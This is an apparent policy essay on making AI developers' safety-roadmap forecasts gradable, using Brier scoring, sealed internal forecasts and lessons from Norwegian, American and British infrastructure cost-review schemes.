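The distinction is essential to trust. A customer who thinks a developer made an honest scheduling error can still believe what the developer says about safeguards already in place. If the developer knowingly gave a false date, the customer has reason to doubt those statements too, and may have no way to check them.

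Penalties depend on intent when the law or ordinary fairness requires it, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under a standard rule from decision theory, an authority should punish only if

odds of misrepresentation > cost of punishing an honest company ÷ cost of letting a dishonest one go

If punishing an honest company is as bad as failing to punish a dishonest one, the authority needs a probability of misrepresentation above 50 percent, which is how legal probabilists interpret the usual standard in civil cases. At 53 percent the case for a penalty would barely succeed, and at 36 percent it would fail. If punishing an honest company is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, which is well above both figures. Demanding to see the compute budgets would harm an honest company much less than a penalty would. If making that demand unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as failing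 to make it when needed, the threshold is about 9 percent, so either figure would justify the demand.

The choice of remedy also depends on intent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend countering deception by making promoters share the financial risk, auditing their forecasts strictly and, in the worst cases, imposing criminal penalties. Britain's Department for Transport, for example, proposed that local authorities pay at least 10 percent of the cost of a large scheme, or 25 percent for light rail. A financial stake discourages promoters from submitting estimates they know are too low. It may do little to restrain promoters who sincerely believe their estimates and expect never to pay for an overrun. Sincere promoters need to see how similar projects turned out, which dishonest ones may already know.

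## Designing safety forecasts that can be judged

OpenAI's compute pledge is hard to judge mainly because the company published no yearly schedule, no method of calculation and no estimate of how likely it was to deliver. A developer could record all of these on the day it makes a promise. The most useful records are those that let readers tell an honest mistake from a lie.

### Probabilities and a fixed test

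A checkable forecast might give a 70 percent chance that, by 30 June, an outside security firm will have tried for two weeks to copy the developer's model weights and failed. The security goal on Anthropic's roadmap is harder to grade. It is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, which one grader could take to mean 60 percent of the list and another 90 percent. If a developer changes the wording of a forecast, the grader should treat the new version as a second forecast and still score the original.

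The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a stated probability into a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the developer meets the goal and 0 if it misses.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the developer meets the goal | Penalty if it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 |

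Suppose a developer privately believes a safeguard has a 60 percent chance of being ready on time, and its forecast is penalized by the squared error. If it reports 60 percent, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If it reports 90 percent, the average rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. The increase of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point exaggeration. This relationship holds whatever the developer believes, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the probability it believes.

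Stated probabilities also make missed dates more informative. If a developer gives each of ten independent goals a 90 percent chance and those probabilities are accurate, it will miss four or more of them only about one time in 80. The Brier rule measures overconfidence, but it would give the same bad score to a sincerely overconfident developer and a dishonest one.

A developer can improve its score by choosing easy goals. If it is sure to publish some document on time, it can state 99 percent and get a nearly perfect score. Graders can remove this advantage by comparing its score with those of outsiders who forecast the same goal. They can also ask for a probability for each of the next four quarters, so that a developer can't name only a distant date it is sure to meet. A harder problem is that the developer controls whether the goal is met. If it gave a goal a 20 percent chance, its scoring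 penalty is 0.64 if it meets the goal but only 0.04 if it abandons it. Regulators and customers would therefore have to reward finished safeguards separately.

### When exaggeration pays more than a good score

The Brier rule encourages honesty only if the score matters more to the forecaster than the gain from a hopeful statement. Let g be what a developer would gain by raising its stated probability from 0 to 100 percent, and suppose that smaller increases bring proportionate gains. Let w be what one full penalty point costs it. The exaggeration that pays best is then

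exaggeration = g ÷ (2w)

If g and w are both $10 million, the result is 0.5, so a developer that believes a safeguard has an even chance of working would announce that it is certain to work. Limiting the exaggeration to 5 percentage points would take a w of $100 million. No finite w removes the exaggeration completely, because squaring makes the penalty for a small exaggeration tiny. The figures are invented, but they suggest that publishing scores nobody acts on would do little to restrain a company with a large sale at stake.

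### Sealing the private forecast

To tell error from misrepresentation, a grader needs the developer's private estimate as well as its public one. When a developer announces a date for a safeguard, it could deposit its internal forecast with an outside body, to be opened after that date. If the safeguard arrived late and the sealed forecast matched the public one, the developer was probably sincere. If the sealed forecast was months later than the public date, the developer would have to explain why it gave the public an earlier date. The file should also name whoever approved the announcement and show that this person had seen the internal forecast.

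The developer could keep commercial secrets by depositing only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The code would later prove that the forecast had not been changed. Keeping such records should not be much of a burden, since Anthropic already shares an unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

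The evidence in favour of sealing is indirect. In an early comparison of transit forecasts with results, the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), the US agency that funds such projects, wrote that "inadequate background documentation" limited its ability to find the causes of errors. Better records would have helped it find those causes, but that does not show that they would have deterred anyone from lying.

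A dishonest developer could seal a false forecast that matched its public date. The outside body could make this harder by asking for the schedules and staffing plans that managers use, since a company that falsified those would disrupt its own work. It could also ask several engineers for separate estimates, so that a false file would require more people to lie, each of whom could later become a witness. A company might respond by making sure no one wrote down an estimate, but an empty file would still be useful because it would show that the public date had no recorded basis.

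### Norway's second forecast

Outsiders can also make their own forecast from the same information. If they predict the same early date as the developer and both turn out wrong, the delay was probably hard to foresee. If they predict a much later date and the developer keeps its own, the developer can no longer say that nobody warned it, though it may still sincerely disagree.

Norway has required external review of cost estimates for large public projects since 2000. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, explain how it works for roads. The road authority estimates the cost, and before Parliament votes, consultants examine the estimate and produce their own. The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants by competition and excludes any who have worked on the project. The scheme originally covered projects above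 500 million kroner, about €60 million. The threshold is now 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, according to the Concept research programme's *The State Project Model for large investment projects*.

The P50 estimate is the cost a project has an even chance of staying within, and the P85 estimate is the cost it has an 85 percent chance of staying within. Parliament usually approves a budget slightly below the P85, but the agency has to manage the project to roughly the P50 and needs a ministry's consent to go higher. An AI developer could likewise publish one date it has an even chance of meeting and a later one it has an 85 percent chance of meeting. Readers would then not have to guess how much slack each date contains.

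Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it. The average cost went from 13 percent over budget to 11 percent under, and the share of projects that overran fell from 72 to 27 percent. They concluded that the scheme had reduced overruns but also led the authorities to inflate their estimates. The consultants' estimates were closer, averaging 3 percent above the final cost by the same measure, though the difference from the authorities' estimates was only weakly significant.

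The claim about inflation is doubtful, because Odeck and colleagues measured final costs against the P85, the figure a project should come in below 85 percent of the time. If costs follow a bell curve with the spread they found, a correctly set P85 would leave projects about 18 percent under budget on average, so 11 percent is not excessive. For the same reason, the consultants' smaller margin does not show that they were better forecasters.

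Later results look fairly good. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) reports that about a quarter of 96 government projects overran. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) gives results for both official figures.

| Measured against | Share of projects that stayed within it | Share expected | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
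| The target (P50) | 41 percent | 50 percent | 4.4 percent over |
| The approved budget (about P85) | 74 percent | Slightly under 85 percent | 4.8 percent under |

The Norwegian estimates were therefore somewhat too optimistic at both levels. Without the stated probabilities, a critic could have reported the overrun and a defender could have reported the underrun, but neither could have told whether the forecasters were overconfident.

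The consultants' contribution to the improvement is less clear. Odeck and colleagues found that overruns did not shrink on road projects below 100 million kroner, which suggests that the scheme made the difference for larger ones. But overruns also shrank on larger projects that were still too small for the scheme. The researchers think better habits spread to these projects. Klakegg notes that Norway's road authority had started to estimate costs with probabilities in the mid-1990s, and this may have reduced overruns in both groups. Chapman found that Swedish road and rail projects typically cost only 2.7 percent more than planned, although Sweden has no equivalent review run by its finance ministry.

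The Norwegian scheme has also controlled costs better than schedules. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that 111 projects finished on average 5 percent under budget but ten months late. Only about a third met both their budget and their schedule. If an AI safety panel graded only release dates, developers could similarly meet those dates with safeguards that did not work well.

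The cost review also comes late in a project's life. Volden (2019) notes in *Public funding, perverse incentives, and counterproductive outcomes* that costs in the 12 Norwegian projects with exceptional overruns grew mostly before Parliament approved a budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that governments are often irreversibly committed to a project well before they formally decide to build it. The outside body should therefore collect an AI developer's sealed forecast when the developer first mentions a date in public, rather than waiting for a detailed plan.

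### Grading American transit forecasts

Since 2001, US cities that receive large federal grants for new transit lines have had to compare their forecasts with the results two years after opening and explain the differences. Congress wrote the requirement for these before-and-after studies into law in 2005. A city drafts its own study, but the Federal Transit Administration comments on the draft, publishes a summary and reports to Congress. This is stricter than letting an AI developer evaluate its own forecasts alone, but weaker than having an outsider do the whole evaluation.

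The FTA has also published four reports that compare forecasts with results across many projects. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put them on a common scale in *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023).

| Year of report | Projects with costs within 10 percent of the forecast | Projects with passenger numbers within 20 percent of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
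| 2003 | 57 percent | 32 percent |
| 2007 | 67 percent | 11 percent |
| 2020 | 86 percent | 48 percent |

Cost forecasts clearly became more accurate, but the before-and-after studies can't have caused the largest improvement, because the 2003 report covered lines that opened between 1990 and 2002, and cities had made most of those forecasts before the studies were required. The critical 1990 report may have made forecasters more careful, in which case public grading helped.

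Other explanations are at least as plausible. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) notes that all ten projects in the 1990 report were their cities' first lines of this kind, whereas 50 of the 71 later projects had sponsors with earlier experience. The 1990 report also compared final costs with estimates from preliminary engineering, while the next two reports used estimates from the time of the grant, which are normally closer to the final cost. In the 2007 report, costs were on average 6 percent above the grant-stage estimates but 40 percent above the estimates from when cities were choosing between alternatives. The FTA also introduced risk assessments and closer supervision over the same decades. UC ITS's *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, an undated policy brief, found no research on how such federal changes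 had affected accuracy.

Some cities may now be forecasting too cautiously. GAO lists lines in Seattle, Fort Worth and central Florida that opened 12 to 14 months early. Seattle's transit agency told GAO that the FTA had asked it to push back its opening date and add money for contingencies, because tunnels often cause delays. Cautious dates are safer for people who rely on them, but a regulator that rewards only punctuality will get forecasts with very late dates. The Brier rule discourages this if developers must also give probabilities for earlier dates.

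### Did the British uplifts work?

Britain instead began to require planners to add a percentage to their estimates, based on past overruns. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with an earlier Treasury study. The average overrun fell from 38 to 5 percent. Planners aimed for an even chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects did. Park also examined 68 American projects that had not used the method. Their budgets were meant to give them a 70 percent chance of staying within budget, but only 53 percent did.

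These figures make the method look better than the evidence justifies. The 38 percent came from 50 large public projects of various kinds over the previous 20 years, while Park's were all transport projects. Park counted only projects finished before 2019, which leaves out cancelled projects and some of the slowest. The study also counted only cost increases that occurred after planners had completed the design, although Park acknowledges that much of the growth happens earlier. And if each British project had an even chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of the 39 would do so about one time in ten.

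The American shortfall is too large to be due to chance, but the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods. For roads alone, which made up most of the sample, the difference in average overruns was not statistically significant. The uplifts probably helped, but we can't tell from Park's data how much.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether such a correction works when forecasters lie. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce deliberate bias too, if an independent agency checks the forecast. Park's results are consistent with Kahneman's view but don't test it, because nobody knows which of the earlier estimates were dishonest.

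The uplifts can lead promoters to submit lower figures, and they can also lead managers to spend the larger budget just because it is available. Similarly, a developer with a generous deadline could let its safety team work without urgency until the last few weeks.

### Making forecasters pay for bad forecasts

Besides a financial stake, learning and reputation can discipline agents who deal with the same principal regularly, as Volden notes. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) tried to use reputation this way by giving cities information about the quality of contractors' work on transit forecasts. A public record for each AI developer could do the same for customers. Regulators could also require developers with poor scores to do more testing before release, or to pay a deposit that they lose if a sealed forecast contradicts a public one.

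A new penalty could also help show why forecasts were too hopeful, since it would deter exaggeration more than sincere optimism. If a developer's forecasts became much more cautious as soon as the penalty took effect, before there were any new results, the earlier ones were probably not its best estimates. The test is imperfect because a penalty might also make a careless but honest developer check its work.

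Penalties for lateness can lead a developer to release an unfinished safeguard on the due date, or to define the goal so loosely that almost anything would satisfy it. Penalizing a developer for contradicting its own sealed forecast avoids the first problem, because the developer can be late without breaking the rule.

### What AI developers have in late 2026

Most of the new arrangements for overseeing AI companies check what the companies are doing now. Few of them preserve what the companies expected.

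| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it record forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety roadmap | Dated public goals | Yes, but without probabilities, and Anthropic grades itself |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Models and internal information | Only if their job includes keeping the developer's internal estimates |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Probably internal controls | Apparently not |
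| OpenAI's safety cases | Evidence that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use | Not dates, though they could record how well OpenAI expects a safeguard to work |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with more access than outside testers normally get. Anthropic has committed to having them, and by 15 December 2026 it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access, covering evaluators' funding, what they need to see and how to protect their independence. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed shows how useful inside access can be. If embedded evaluators also kept a dated copy of the company's internal schedules, they could compare its public and private forecasts for safeguards in the same way. An evaluator who arrived after a missed date would have to rely on the remaining files and on what people remembered.

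An auditor hired under the White House accord could confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its procedures without learning when the company expected a safeguard to be ready. Checking forecasts too should add little work, since the auditors will already be reading confidential documents.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI reviews each one before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A safety case mainly concerns the present, but it also relies on assumptions about how safeguards will perform in use. If OpenAI wrote down that it expected a filter to stop at least 99 percent of a defined set of attacks over the next six months, a grader could later check that forecast.

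### The risk of fewer and easier goals

The main objection to strict grading is that it will lead companies to publish fewer or easier goals. No developer has to publish a roadmap as detailed as Anthropic's, and a company that gets bad press for missing a date can avoid more of it by setting no dates. Volden retells a story about a badly chosen measure. In 1902 the authorities in Hanoi, hoping to stop the plague, paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and hunters began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed.

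Anthropic's current goals suggest that the worry is reasonable. Two of the five dated goals on its October roadmap are policy documents. For one, due on 15 January 2027, the company has promised to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. It can miss that goal only by publishing nothing. It has also retired its alignment goal and has not set a new one with a target date. But Anthropic was grading itself when all this happened, so strict grading can't be the cause. It also made its security goal more demanding in the same update.

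One reply is that good grading does not penalize ambitious goals heavily. A developer that gives a difficult goal a 30 percent chance and misses it has a Brier penalty of only 0.09. It can keep the ambitious target to motivate its staff, which is part of Anthropic's reason for having a public roadmap, and still tell everyone else that it will probably be late. Missing the goal may still embarrass the developer, since a headline can leave out the 30 percent.

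A stronger remedy is to stop letting companies choose what they forecast. American cities can't leave out an unflattering passenger forecast, because they need one to get a transit grant. Similarly, a regulator could ask every large developer the same questions each year, such as how likely outside testers are to fail to steal its model weights by a given date. Any refusal to answer would be public, and outsiders' forecasts would show which questions were easy. Companies would still lobby over the wording, and because the field changes so quickly, a fixed list might miss the safeguards that matter most.

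The objection is therefore convincing against fining developers for missed dates in a voluntary system, where they can avoid fines by publishing no dates, but it is much weaker against requiring them to answer questions with probabilities. Until developers have to answer such questions, graders should probably be more lenient toward a company that publishes hard goals and misses some of them than toward one that publishes none.
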